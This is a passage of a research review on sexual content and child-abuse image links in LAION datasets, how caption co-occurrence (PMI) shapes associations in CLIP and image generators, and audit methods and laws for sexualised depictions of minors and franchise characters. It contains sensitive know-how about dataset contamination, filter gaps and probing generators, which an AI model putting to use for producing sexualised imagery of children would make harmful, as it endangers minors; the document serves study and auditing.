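LAION-400M, released in 2021, was the first dataset of this size that outsiders could examine closely. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) reported in *LAION-400M* that automatic labelling had marked less than 1% of the dataset's images as explicit. Birhane and colleagues doubted that figure after using the dataset's public search page, where ordinary words for women, female relatives and nationalities returned pornography, including scenes of sexual violence.

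The search page ranked results by CLIP similarity, which could have favoured pornographic pictures, so the team searched the text of all 413,871,335 captions directly. They took three words that had repeatedly brought up pornography, found every caption containing each word, and counted how many also had one of seven sexual or suggestive terms in the caption or the web address. They then looked up the dataset's own labels for those image-caption pairs.

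| Word searched | Matching captions | With a listed term in caption or address | Of those, labelled explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word for South Asian people and culture | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| A word for a woman in a religious order | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| A word for a woman of Latin American descent | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 (8.6%) |

The label also classed 2,291, 863 and 5,724 of these pairs, respectively, as "unsure". It still classed 79% of the suspect pairs for the first word as unlikely to be explicit.

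The percentages are probably too high. One of the seven terms was "hot", which has innocent uses, and a simple search for those three letters would also find them inside "hotel" and "photo". Web addresses of pictures often contain "photo". Some of the label's apparent misses may therefore have been innocent pictures that it labelled correctly. The search could also miss sexual pictures if neither the caption nor the address contained a listed term. The researchers saw pornography on the search page, so it is very unlikely that the whole result is an artefact, but 34.1% is not a reliable estimate of how many of those pictures were sexual.

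Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures whose alt text combined a normal description with sexual words. A label based only on the image can't catch these pairs. A later audit, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues' *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), found that some hateful captions also remained even after strict filtering by the image-based label. A character's name can therefore become linked to sexual content even without a sexual drawing. For example, a site owner could add sexual words to the alt text of an ordinary picture of the bear to attract visitors.

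According to the same audit, nearly 30% of the image-caption pairs in LAION's English subset, about 700 million, are duplicates. If many people repost one sexual picture of a character with its caption, a model may train on that pair many times.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to photographs of real children being abused. Thiel, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for them without viewing the pictures. He compared the dataset's images with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from known abuse images. He also used classifiers and looked for images whose embeddings were close to those of known abuse images. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations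 had validated 1,008.

The child abuse images came from many places, including mainstream social networks and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION had tried to filter out illegal content with CLIP embeddings, but the filter missed these images.

LAION withdrew the dataset on the day it learned of the full report, and the following August it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes (LAION, 2024). These and further hashes from Thiel matched 2,236 links, about 1 in 2.6 million, and LAION removed them all. It also released a stricter version without most of the pictures its detector had scored as sexual, removing 176 million pairs, or 3% of the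 original.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of abuse links. It also points out that many of the links were probably dead by then, so fewer images would have been accessible. But the number is an upper bound only for material the partner organisations already knew about. Thiel had also found new candidates that outside parties later verified, so the existing lists were incomplete. According to the AI Incident Database, he had concentrated on links that LAION's classifier had already flagged, and would have missed many that it had not flagged.

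These findings concern real children, not drawn characters, but they show that even illegal pictures, which LAION was trying to exclude, got through the filters. Sexual fan art could get in much more easily because LAION deliberately kept legal sexual material. Hash lists also do little to catch it, since experts add a picture only after judging it to be abuse material, and a lawful drawing of a grown-up princess would not qualify. Of LAION's two cleaned versions, only the stricter one would remove most such drawings, provided the detector recognised them as sexual.

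### Counting sexual captions for franchise names

No published count appears to show how often captions in a web-scale dataset combine a children's franchise name with sexual words. Baio's count comes closest because it covers characters' names, but it didn't separate sexual captions from others. It lists 520 pictures for Mickey Mouse among the 12 million. The search tool went offline in December 2023, so nobody can use it to check how many had sexual captions.

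The other audits give only a very wide range. If Mickey Mouse's captions were sexual as often as LAION-5B's detector flagged pictures in general, which was 3% of the time, about 16 of the 520 would be sexual. At the 34.1% that Birhane and colleagues found for their first word, 177 would be. The true figure is more likely to be near or below the lower end, because Birhane's team chose their three words after searches for them kept returning pornography. A famous character's name also appears in captions for toys, lunchboxes and DVDs, which lower the sexual share, and Hong and colleagues found that shopping sites were the most common kind of source in CommonPool. A character with less merchandise and an active adult fandom could have a much higher share.

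These datasets probably included some sexual fan content involving franchise characters, because crawlers copied sites where fans post, LAION's pipeline discarded the ratings, and its labels missed some sexual material. This does not show that any franchise's name appears in sexual captions unusually often. Testing that requires comparing the name with others, and pointwise mutual information is a suitable measure. If 3% of all captions are sexual but only 1% of the captions with the bear's name are, the score is ln(0.01/0.03), or about −1.1. The negative score means that the name appears in sexual captions less often than chance would predict, even if there are thousands of such captions.

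An existing method could supply the missing count. *SoUnD Framework (2023)* examined how LAION-400M represents queer identities by running a topic classifier on captions containing identity terms and a separate classifier for sexual content on the images. A list of franchise names could replace the identity terms. The image classifier would be essential because a text search would miss a sexual drawing whose caption gives only the character's name.

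## How do caption statistics become associations inside a model?

When two things appear together in image-caption pairs more often than by chance, training tends to link them inside the model. The form of CLIP's loss explains why. Researchers have measured the effect for everyday objects, for gender and, less directly, for franchise characters. Nobody has measured it for sexual content and a children's franchise, so that link is still an inference.

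### PMI with invented numbers

For two concepts x and y, the formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x) is the share of image-caption pairs that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both.

Suppose a dataset has 400 million image-caption pairs, and a detector flags 4 million of the pictures, or 1%, as explicit. A certain franchise is named in 40,000 captions, and 2,000 of those are paired with explicit pictures. If the name made no difference, only about 400 would be. The count in this example is five times as high, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 5, or about 1.61. Yet 38,000 of the franchise's captions, or 95%, are paired with pictures that are not explicit.

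The score is unreliable for rare names. If a character appears in only four captions and one of the pictures is explicit, that single picture raises the ratio to 25 and the PMI to 3.2. When Qu and Xie calculated PMI for LAION-400M, they kept only words that appeared more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718. They also added constants to the counts, because many pairs of words never appear together and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Their method treats each word separately, so it would need changes to handle a name like Snow White, whose two words mostly appear in captions about weather, paint and clothes.

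### Why CLIP's training leads to PMI

CLIP is trained to pick out the true caption for each picture in a batch. The best strategy is to compare how often a caption goes with similar pictures with how often it appears in general. The one-word caption "photo" is common for every kind of picture, so it provides no evidence. The comparison can be written as p(caption | picture) / p(caption), which equals the ratio inside the PMI formula.

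CLIP's loss uses the exponential of the similarity divided by the temperature T. It is therefore lowest when

similarity / T = ln [ p(picture, caption) / (p(picture) p(caption)) ] + a constant

The right-hand side is the PMI of the picture and the caption, plus a constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates this result from earlier work and uses it to explain why CLIP's embeddings are so useful for classification. At a temperature of 0.07, a ratio of 5 adds about 0.11 to the ideal cosine similarity, slightly more than the gap between the right caption and the closest wrong one in the earlier cartoon bear example.

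The formula for one picture and one whole caption also covers groups of pictures and captions. If someone draws explicit pictures and captions naming the imaginary franchise at random from the dataset and works out the ideal ratio for each combination, the average is 5, the same as the ratio from the simple count. Counting captions can therefore indicate what an ideal CLIP would learn.

Real encoders only approximate this ideal. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may not find the best solution and that a single embedding for each picture and caption can't represent every pattern of ratios. For example, the ideal score for a combination that never occurs would be minus infinity, but cosine similarity can't go below −1, so CLIP must give the combination a finite score that depends on what it has learned about the parts.

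The denoising network in a text-to-image model instead learns which pictures go with a caption, without dividing by how common those pictures are. If the network reproduced its training data exactly, prompts worded like the captions that name the imaginary franchise would produce explicit pictures 5% of the time, compared with 1% for captions in general. The 5% matters to a parent who types in the name, while a researcher who wants to know whether the name makes a difference would look at the ratio of 5. Many generators also use guidance, a technique that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each prediction, so an association could be stronger in the output than in the data.

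### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Qu and Xie tested whether PMI affects what CLIP can recognise. They chose 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions, each combining an object from a standard recognition test with something else a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator turned each caption into a picture. The researchers then tested whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M could identify the object in each picture.

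CLIP named the object more accurately when the PMI of the pair was high. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight line. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. A correlation so close to 1 must describe averages over groups of pictures, since a single answer can only be right or wrong. PMI therefore predicts the trend very well but is little help in predicting whether CLIP will get a particular picture right.

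Rare objects don't explain the result, because PMI already allows for how common each word is. The image generator may have drawn unusual combinations badly, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Qu and Xie report that the generated pictures looked realistic, and they ran a second test on real photographs, into which they pasted a small picture of another object. Pasting in an object that rarely appears with the main one lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and the correlation with PMI was 0.75.

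Across four versions of CLIP, the gap between the extremes was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8). Further training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap for such photographs from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the pattern for the generated pictures.

The effect also carries over to chatbots that use CLIP to process pictures. Qu and Xie built a version of LLaVA on the same CLIP and found accuracy gaps of about 15 points on two sets of questions about pictures, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62. They then tested the public version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI has not released the training data for its CLIP, but PMI from LAION-400M still predicted the chatbot's accuracy, with gaps of 10 and 13 points. Large collections of web captions probably have similar co-occurrence patterns, so counts from a public dataset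 may be informative about commercial models trained on secret data.

All these results concern accuracy. A model that recognises a broom more easily next to a dustpan won't necessarily add a dustpan whenever someone asks for a broom. LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" about high-PMI pairs is closer to an association, because it suggests the chatbot may report things that aren't in the picture. But Qu and Xie measured the correlation, 0.77, on questions whose right answer was "yes", so some of it may reflect better recognition of familiar pairs.

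### From captions to generated pictures

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used gender as an example to measure what an image generator adds that the prompt didn't request. Software found the people in LAION-400M's pictures and labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million of them. The team then took a long list of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they collected the captions that contained it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share whose pictures showed women.

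Next, they used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each word from a prompt that did not mention gender, and calculated the women's share again. A linear fit based on the women's share in the captioned pictures accounted for 64% of the variation between words in one version and 63% in the other. For CLIP, they compared how similar each word's embedding was to pictures of women and to pictures of men. The linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the test pictures. They summarise these results as direct co-occurrence predicting 60 to 70% of the gender bias in both kinds of model.

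This is the best evidence that caption statistics lead a model to add content the prompt didn't request. The prompts didn't specify gender, and the gender proportions in the generated pictures largely matched those in the data. But this is a correlation, since nobody retrained Stable Diffusion on altered captions to see whether its output changed. The counts also come from a related dataset, whereas both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B. Better-matched counts might have predicted the output more accurately.

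Between 30% and 40% of the variation remains unexplained. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect co-occurrence may account for some of the rest. A word can pick up an association from another word that often appears beside it. Suppose many captions name the cartoon bear together with a fox from the same series, and the fox is popular in sexual fan art. The bear's name might then acquire some of the fox's association, even if nobody has drawn the bear that way. A count of the bear's own sexual captions would miss this.

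The team also tried to predict racial bias, but the results were inconclusive because the words they studied appeared too rarely with people who weren't white. A count for a small franchise could also include too few examples to support a conclusion.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models that differed in training data, size and design. They measured how strongly each model associated various groups, including flowers and insects, women and men, and young and old people, with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of these associations better than any other factor, while network design made very little difference. The results support the view that such associations come mainly from the data, although none of the tests involved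 sexual content.

### Generic words that produce a character

There is also evidence of associations for franchise characters, although it shows related words producing the character rather than the reverse. When He and colleagues gave image generators the words "videogame, plumber", they consistently got Mario, even though neither word names him or mentions his cap or moustache.

The team was mainly interested in safeguards against copyright infringement, but it also looked for the kind of word that has this effect. A language model suggested words for each of the 50 characters. The researchers ranked these words by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of the character's name, by how often they appeared with the name in a body of text, or by asking a language model to choose. They then gave the top words to the generator and counted how many characters appeared.

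Ranking words by how often they co-occurred with a character in LAION's captions worked best for most list lengths. With only five words chosen this way per character, the generator produced almost as many recognisable characters as it did from 60-word descriptions, and with 20 words it produced more. He and colleagues also ranked words by co-occurrence in three large collections of plain text, but those rankings were less effective. This suggests that the generator learned these links from image-caption pairs. If it were relying on general facts about Mario that any text about games would contain, the plain-text rankings should have worked about as well.

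The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of association. The team ranked words by how often they appeared with the name, without correcting for how common they were in general, as PMI does. More importantly, the suggested words were meant to describe how the characters look, and a detailed enough description will produce a picture resembling a character even if the model has no special link between those words and the character. "Videogame, plumber" is stronger evidence of an association than a longer list because it says so little about the character's appearance.

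*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) draws on the same work to argue that the generators reproduce a character's identity rather than a particular training picture. The generators draw Mario in many poses, styles and scenes, and the paper's examples apparently don't match any picture in the training data. A model that has learned a character in this way can put it in scenes that nobody has drawn.

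### Combinations that are missing from the data

A model can combine concepts it has seen only separately, an ability called compositional generalisation. This ability can arise because learning to control colour and shape separately is an efficient way to reproduce many coloured shapes. The model can then combine a colour and a shape that never appeared together in its training pictures.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a small image generator on four of the eight possible combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The model could learn to draw the other four. This ability appeared rather suddenly, which the team explained with simple arithmetic. A picture is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the whole picture is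 right 12.5% of the time, but if each improves to 90%, the figure rises to 73%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like a sudden new ability. When one of the concepts was rare in the training data, the model needed much more training before it could combine that concept with others.

Variety in the training pictures matters more than their number, according to recent experiments. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on about 15,000 pictures each of coloured shapes, leaving out some combinations of shape and colour. The generators got about 40% of the missing combinations right when each shape had appeared in only two colours on average, and all of them right when each had appeared in at least six. Showing more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results.

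If characters behave like coloured shapes, a character that appears in the data at parties, on beaches and in toy shops should be easier to place in a new setting than one that always appears in the same scene, even if none of those pictures is sexual. It is far from certain that characters do behave this way, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. Sethi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed low for one simple pair of skills, shape and number of objects, regardless of how many combinations the generator had trained on. Okawa and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion could draw lizards in unusual colours but had trouble with pandas, changing the background or the lighting instead. Its training images probably showed pandas in only one colour scheme.

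*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) also provides evidence from more realistic pictures. One of its test prompts is a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions in the training data contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described such a scene. One was for a page from an old book, with a cow on one crest and a candlestick on another. Two words can therefore appear in the same caption without the picture combining the things they name.

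CLIP's ability to handle new combinations is more disputed. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues collected photographs of objects that had never appeared together in a given model's training data. CLIP models matched these photographs to their captions nearly as well as they matched photographs of familiar combinations. The best predictor of success was how often each object had appeared in the training data, with or without the others.

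This seems to contradict the 14-point gap that Qu and Xie found, but their test was harder. They required CLIP's first choice to be correct, while Wiedemer and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct match was among the top ten. Wiedemer and colleagues also used ordinary photographs, which show plausible combinations, and a new combination of several objects could still include pairs CLIP had seen. CLIP can probably recognise new combinations, but it makes more mistakes with them. Image generators may handle them better than CLIP does. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a classifier built from an image generator did better than CLIP on examples unlike those it had trained on.

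The same ability means a model can produce harmful combinations even when its training data contains no such picture. In principles adopted by Google, OpenAI, Stability AI and other companies, the child-safety organisation Thorn (2024) warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with non-sexual depictions of children. Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing only abuse material from the training data is not enough. Both statements are about children, not franchise characters in general.

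A model may not need a studio's own pictures to reproduce a franchise's characters. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content they had never explicitly trained on. A model could learn what a cartoon character looks like from the photographs of toys, costumes and theme parks that people share freely, and learn about nudity from pictures of adults. If it then produces a sexualised picture of the character on request, that is not evidence that the training data contained sexual fan art.

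### What carries over to children's franchises

There is good evidence that co-occurrence in captions predicts much of what models associate with a word, and that image generators learn links between franchise characters and the words around them. It is plausible that sexual fan content also leads to sexual output for a character's name, because CLIP's loss is computed the same way for sexual pictures as for any others. But it is hard to say how large this effect would be.

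One difference is that the share of women in pictures for a given word can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, while the explicit share for a children's franchise is probably a few per cent at most. A prediction of the gender share that is wrong by a few points is still useful. For the explicit share, an error of that size would be as large as the whole difference between the imaginary franchise's 5% and the general rate of 1%. We therefore can't expect the line that Girrbach and colleagues fitted for gender to predict such small differences.

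The wording of the captions matters too. Suppose 1,500 of the imaginary franchise's 2,000 explicit pictures have a sexual word in the caption, while the other 500 have only the name and harmless words. The model can learn to link those 1,500 pictures mainly with the sexual word. An innocent request has no such word, so the best guide to its outcome is the 38,500 captions that name the franchise without one. Only 500 of those, or 1.3%, have explicit pictures.

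Now suppose that three-quarters of explicit pictures in the dataset have a sexual word in the caption, and that no other pictures do. Among captions without such a word, 0.25% have explicit pictures. The franchise's rate among these captions is still about five times the general one, so the PMI hardly changes, but the risk for an innocent request falls from 5% to 1.3%. Explicit fan art captioned with only the character's name therefore contributes more to unprompted sexualisation than explicit fan art with a sexual word in its caption.

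If merchandise dominates a famous character's captions and makes the PMI negative, a model that followed its training data would instead produce fewer sexual pictures for the character's name than for a generic phrase such as "cartoon bear".

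## How is the link measured, and what have tests found?

Researchers look for associations in a model's embeddings, the images it ranks highest for a given text, its internal features and the images it generates. Tests have repeatedly found that image models associate girls and women with sexual content. No published test appears to have measured the same association for children's franchises. When a character is a minor, laws in several countries limit what testers may generate, so methods that don't generate images are especially useful.

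### Comparing embeddings

An embedding association test checks whether one group of names or pictures lies closer to an idea than another group does. It uses four sets. X and Y hold the items to compare, such as the names of franchise characters and neutral phrases like "cartoon bear". A and B hold words for two contrasting ideas, in this case sexual words and everyday ones. Each item w gets a score:

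s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The score is positive if the item is closer on average to the sexual words. The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If X and Y have the same number of items, d cannot be higher than 2.

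A tester can run this test on franchise names without generating images, because CLIP's text encoder can produce all the embeddings. They would pair each character's name with a phrase for the same kind of character, then put both into several neutral sentences, since small changes in wording shift an embedding. Suppose four names score −0.06, −0.05, −0.04 and −0.01, and their matching phrases score −0.09, −0.08, −0.08 and −0.07. The means are −0.04 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of all eight scores is about 0.024, so d is about 1.6. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and none of the others gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

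The effect is large and statistically significant, but all eight scores are negative, so every name is still closer to the everyday words than to the sexual ones. The effect size shows only that the names are closer to the sexual words than their matching phrases are. It doesn't measure how often a generator would produce a sexualised picture.

Wolfe and colleagues used this formula on nine CLIP models, with pictures in place of names. Their first test used photographs of ten women posing with angry, sad and happy faces, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions to women they see as sexual objects, and the team tested whether CLIP does something similar. In seven of the nine models, words for anger were significantly closer to the photographs of women in shirts than to those of women in bras, with effect sizes of up to 1.37. Five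 models showed the same pattern for sadness, but most showed no significant effect for happiness.

The team also compared photographs of professional women with photographs of men in the same jobs. Sexual descriptions were relatively closer to the women, and job titles to the men. This difference was significant in eight models for business executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. Each group had only 20 photographs, which the team picked from image searches, so a different selection might have changed the weaker results.

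The results for individual models also show why an embedding test can't replace a test of the output. The CLIP model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, while the one that steers VQGAN-CLIP showed large effects for both. Yet both generators sexualised girls. Stable Diffusion's denoising network could have learned that association from its own training pairs, and a test of CLIP wouldn't detect it there. It's also possible that the emotion test measures something too different from sexualised output to predict it.

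### Retrieving the closest pictures

CLIP embeds texts and pictures in the same space, so a tester can find the pictures in a collection that are closest to a given text. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 374 words for traits, jobs and other social labels. They used FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, balanced by race and gender. They put each word into a short caption, retrieved the 100 faces with the highest cosine similarity, and counted how many belonged to each group.

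They summarised the counts by normalised entropy, which is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one appears. With two groups, a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. They also calculated an effect size for each word and group. They took the average similarity between the word and the group's pictures, subtracted the average for everyone else's pictures, and divided the result by the standard deviation over the whole collection.

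The choice of image collection affects how much a result shows about the model. Birhane and colleagues' searches of LAION-400M reflected the dataset's contents as well as CLIP's ranking. FairFace contains only faces, in equal numbers for each group, so an uneven result must come mainly from the model.

To adapt the method to franchises, a tester could collect drawings of adult characters from no known franchise, half in swimwear and half in everyday clothes, and search them with a franchise character's name. If 80 of the top 100 results for the name showed swimwear, but only 50 did for "cartoon bear", the difference would suggest that the name is associated with swimwear. A character who lives by the sea might get the same result because the name is linked to the beach, so the tester would also need to check the name against beach scenes without people.

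Retrieval can exaggerate a small difference because it counts only the closest pictures. If swimwear pictures are all very slightly closer to the name, they can fill most of the top 100 even though the average similarities are almost the same, so it is best to report the effect size as well.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested four CLIP models, including one that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. The adjusted model had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. The team concludes that correcting one bias can make another worse. That is plausible, but the adjustment may not explain the whole difference, because the adjusted model and the original OpenAI model they compared it with used different versions of CLIP's image encoder.

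The same kind of search can retrieve words. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, ranked 11,913 words, including many sexual and offensive ones, by how close they were to a given text. Sexual words were among the closest to the names of some actresses, all of them adults. A tester could run this search on a character's name in seconds. But finding no sexual words near the top would not rule out an association. The 20 words closest to an innocent phrase about a landscape were all harmless, even though a different test by the same team linked the phrase to offensive content.

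### Inspecting what is inside the model

That other test was model inversion, which makes a picture with CLIP alone. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the picture's embedding is close to that of a chosen text. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the landscape phrase three times, and an automatic safety checker flagged all three pictures. Many of the words closest to one of these pictures were obscene or insulting. The checker also flagged 94 of 100 pictures made from one actress's name.

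The checker flagged fewer of the pictures made from celebrities' names when the team used a CLIP model trained on LAION's two-billion-pair English dataset, and more when they used one trained on LAION-400M. This fits the view that the training data matters. However, the checker compares CLIP embeddings, so it might flag a picture that was optimised using CLIP even if the picture doesn't look sexual to a person. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that biases found by inversion may not appear when people use CLIP for other purposes.

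Other researchers examine individual features, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier work that found that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same concept whether it is photographed, drawn or named in text. If CLIP had such a neuron for a franchise character, a tester could check whether sexual pictures of adults also activate it.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Each feature is more likely than a neuron to stand for one concept. If features for the character and for nudity are often active together on innocent prompts, the model may associate the two. To show that the association affects the output, the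 tester must switch off the nudity feature and check whether the pictures change.

Kale and colleagues report that nobody has yet explored this approach for auditing whether a model can generate CSAM. One obstacle is that researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the pictures that activate it or by generating new ones. They may also run legal risks by seeking out models trained on abuse images. Kale and colleagues suggest developing audits that don't need a finished picture, such as audits that examine a generator's internal state before it has removed all the noise.

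### Counting sexualised pictures

The most direct test of unprompted sexualisation is to generate pictures from neutral prompts and classify them. The best-known example is still the early study by Wolfe and colleagues. With each of two generators, they made 100 pictures of girls and 100 of boys at each of seven ages, 2,800 in all. Their classifier sorted the pictures into five categories, three of which they counted as sexualised: pornographic photographs, pornographic drawings, and suggestive photographs.

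The widely quoted rates of 73% for VQGAN-CLIP and 42% for Stable Diffusion are the highest across the seven ages for girls, so the typical rates were lower. Each rate is based on 100 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap between girls and boys.

The manual check was narrower than the headline figures suggest. For ethical reasons, the researchers looked only at pictures of 18-year-olds, and only at those from VQGAN-CLIP. No person checked the pictures of younger girls or any of Stable Diffusion's output. For the 18-year-olds, the classifier and the two researchers gave these results:

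| Who judged the pictures | Women flagged as sexualised | Men flagged as sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifier | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The classifier exaggerated the relative gap between the sexes, but the bias is very large even by the researchers' own counts. In the classifier's results, sexualised pictures were about 16 times as common for women as for men, while the researchers' counts give ratios of about 8 and 7.

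A test of a children's franchise would probably need far more than 100 pictures. In the earlier imaginary example, 1.3% of the franchise's captions without a sexual word had explicit pictures, compared with 0.25% of such captions in general. If a generator reproduced those rates, 100 pictures for the franchise's name would include one or two explicit ones, and 100 for a generic phrase would probably include none. A tester would need about 1,100 pictures for each prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

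Even then, the classifier's errors could hide the difference. In 1,100 pictures for each prompt, the name would produce about 14 explicit ones and the generic phrase about 3. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent pictures would add about 22 false alarms to each count. People would have to check the flagged pictures by hand, which may be illegal or distressing if the character is a child.

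### What newer tests have found

*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* is a 2025 study of whether models treat Black girls as older and more sexual than their white peers, a bias that researchers have documented in people. It includes 360 pictures from each of four image generators. Six people from a panel of 192 in the United States judged each picture, estimating the subject's age and rating how revealing the clothes were on a five-point scale.

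The raters found racial differences in apparent age as well as clothing in pictures from Playground and Meta's generator. In the oldest group, whom the prompts described as 18, Black subjects looked 3.5 years older than white ones in Playground's pictures and 2.2 years older in Meta's. The two other generators showed no consistent racial gap in clothing or age, but raters judged the clothes in their pictures more revealing overall in the two older age groups, so a generator can sexualise both racial groups even when it shows no gap between them.

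Each prompt in this study contained an adjective about attractiveness, and one of those adjectives was openly sexual, so the results can't show how often the generators sexualise girls unasked. But the prompts for Black and white girls differed only in race, so the adjectives alone can't explain the differences in the results. The same comparison would work for a franchise character's name and a generic phrase.

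*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* also covers language models. The researchers asked each model to invent profiles for two girls, one with a name common among Black women and the other with a name common among white women, and to give each girl one of two outcomes. The bias score is the share of Black girls who got the harsher or more sexual outcome minus the share of white girls who got it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.20 on an outcome that implied sexual activity. If exactly one girl in each pair got that outcome, it went to the Black girl 60% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 scored zero. A similar text-only test could use characters' names instead, as long as the outcomes did not describe a minor sexually.

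Later the same year, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined pictures of men, women and non-binary people made by two open-weight generators. The prompts described features such as hair, eyes or general appearance. Sixty women and non-binary people who regularly used social media rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each. They found explicit content in 22%, even though one generator's developers had trained it only on pictures they considered safe for work.

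The raters in that study often disagreed about what counted as sexualised. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.57 for nudity and sexualisation, compared with 0.77 for skin tone. Part of the uncertainty in such rates therefore comes from the vagueness of the concept, which a better classifier would not remove.

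In the most recent of these studies, from April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted generators' starting noise to raise the scores of reward models. They measured sexualisation both with a classifier and by the share of the visible person that was bare skin, because a picture can become more revealing without triggering a classifier. With the reward model PickScore, bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. In one generator, the share of pictures the classifier flagged rose by 25%. The three generators were open-weight models, then about two years old.

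None of these studies tested the leading commercial generators of late 2026, and developers publish little about their own tests. Kale and colleagues read the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. OpenAI reported evaluations related to CSAM for its video generators Sora and Sora 2. In its documents for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, Google reported no evaluation concerning children, explicit content or CSAM. The researchers found no such document for Midjourney or Grok Imagine. They note that a company may have run tests without describing them.

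Even less is known about drawn characters, because all the people in these studies were generic and most of the pictures imitated photographs. A study of franchise characters would need to check both whether a picture shows the right character and whether it is sexualised. There is already a method for the first check, since He and colleagues counted recognisable characters in generated pictures, but nobody appears to have published a count that combines the two.

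### Where drawings of minors are illegal

The law is part of the reason. In the United States, the legality of a sexual picture of an invented child depends largely on whether it is obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, because nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene depictions of minors, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving such cartoons.

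In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin limited how that law applies to material kept at home. The case, *United States v. Anderegg*, concerned AI-generated images of minors. The judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material privately at home. The government appealed the dismissal. The charges of producing and distributing the images stood, so the ruling gives little protection to someone testing a generator, who produces new images.

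The United Kingdom is stricter about drawings. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess a pornographic and obscene image of a child that shows certain sexual acts or focuses on certain parts of the body. The child can be imaginary. The ban also covers a figure with some unchildlike features if the main impression is of a child. Separate, harsher laws apply to images that look like photographs.

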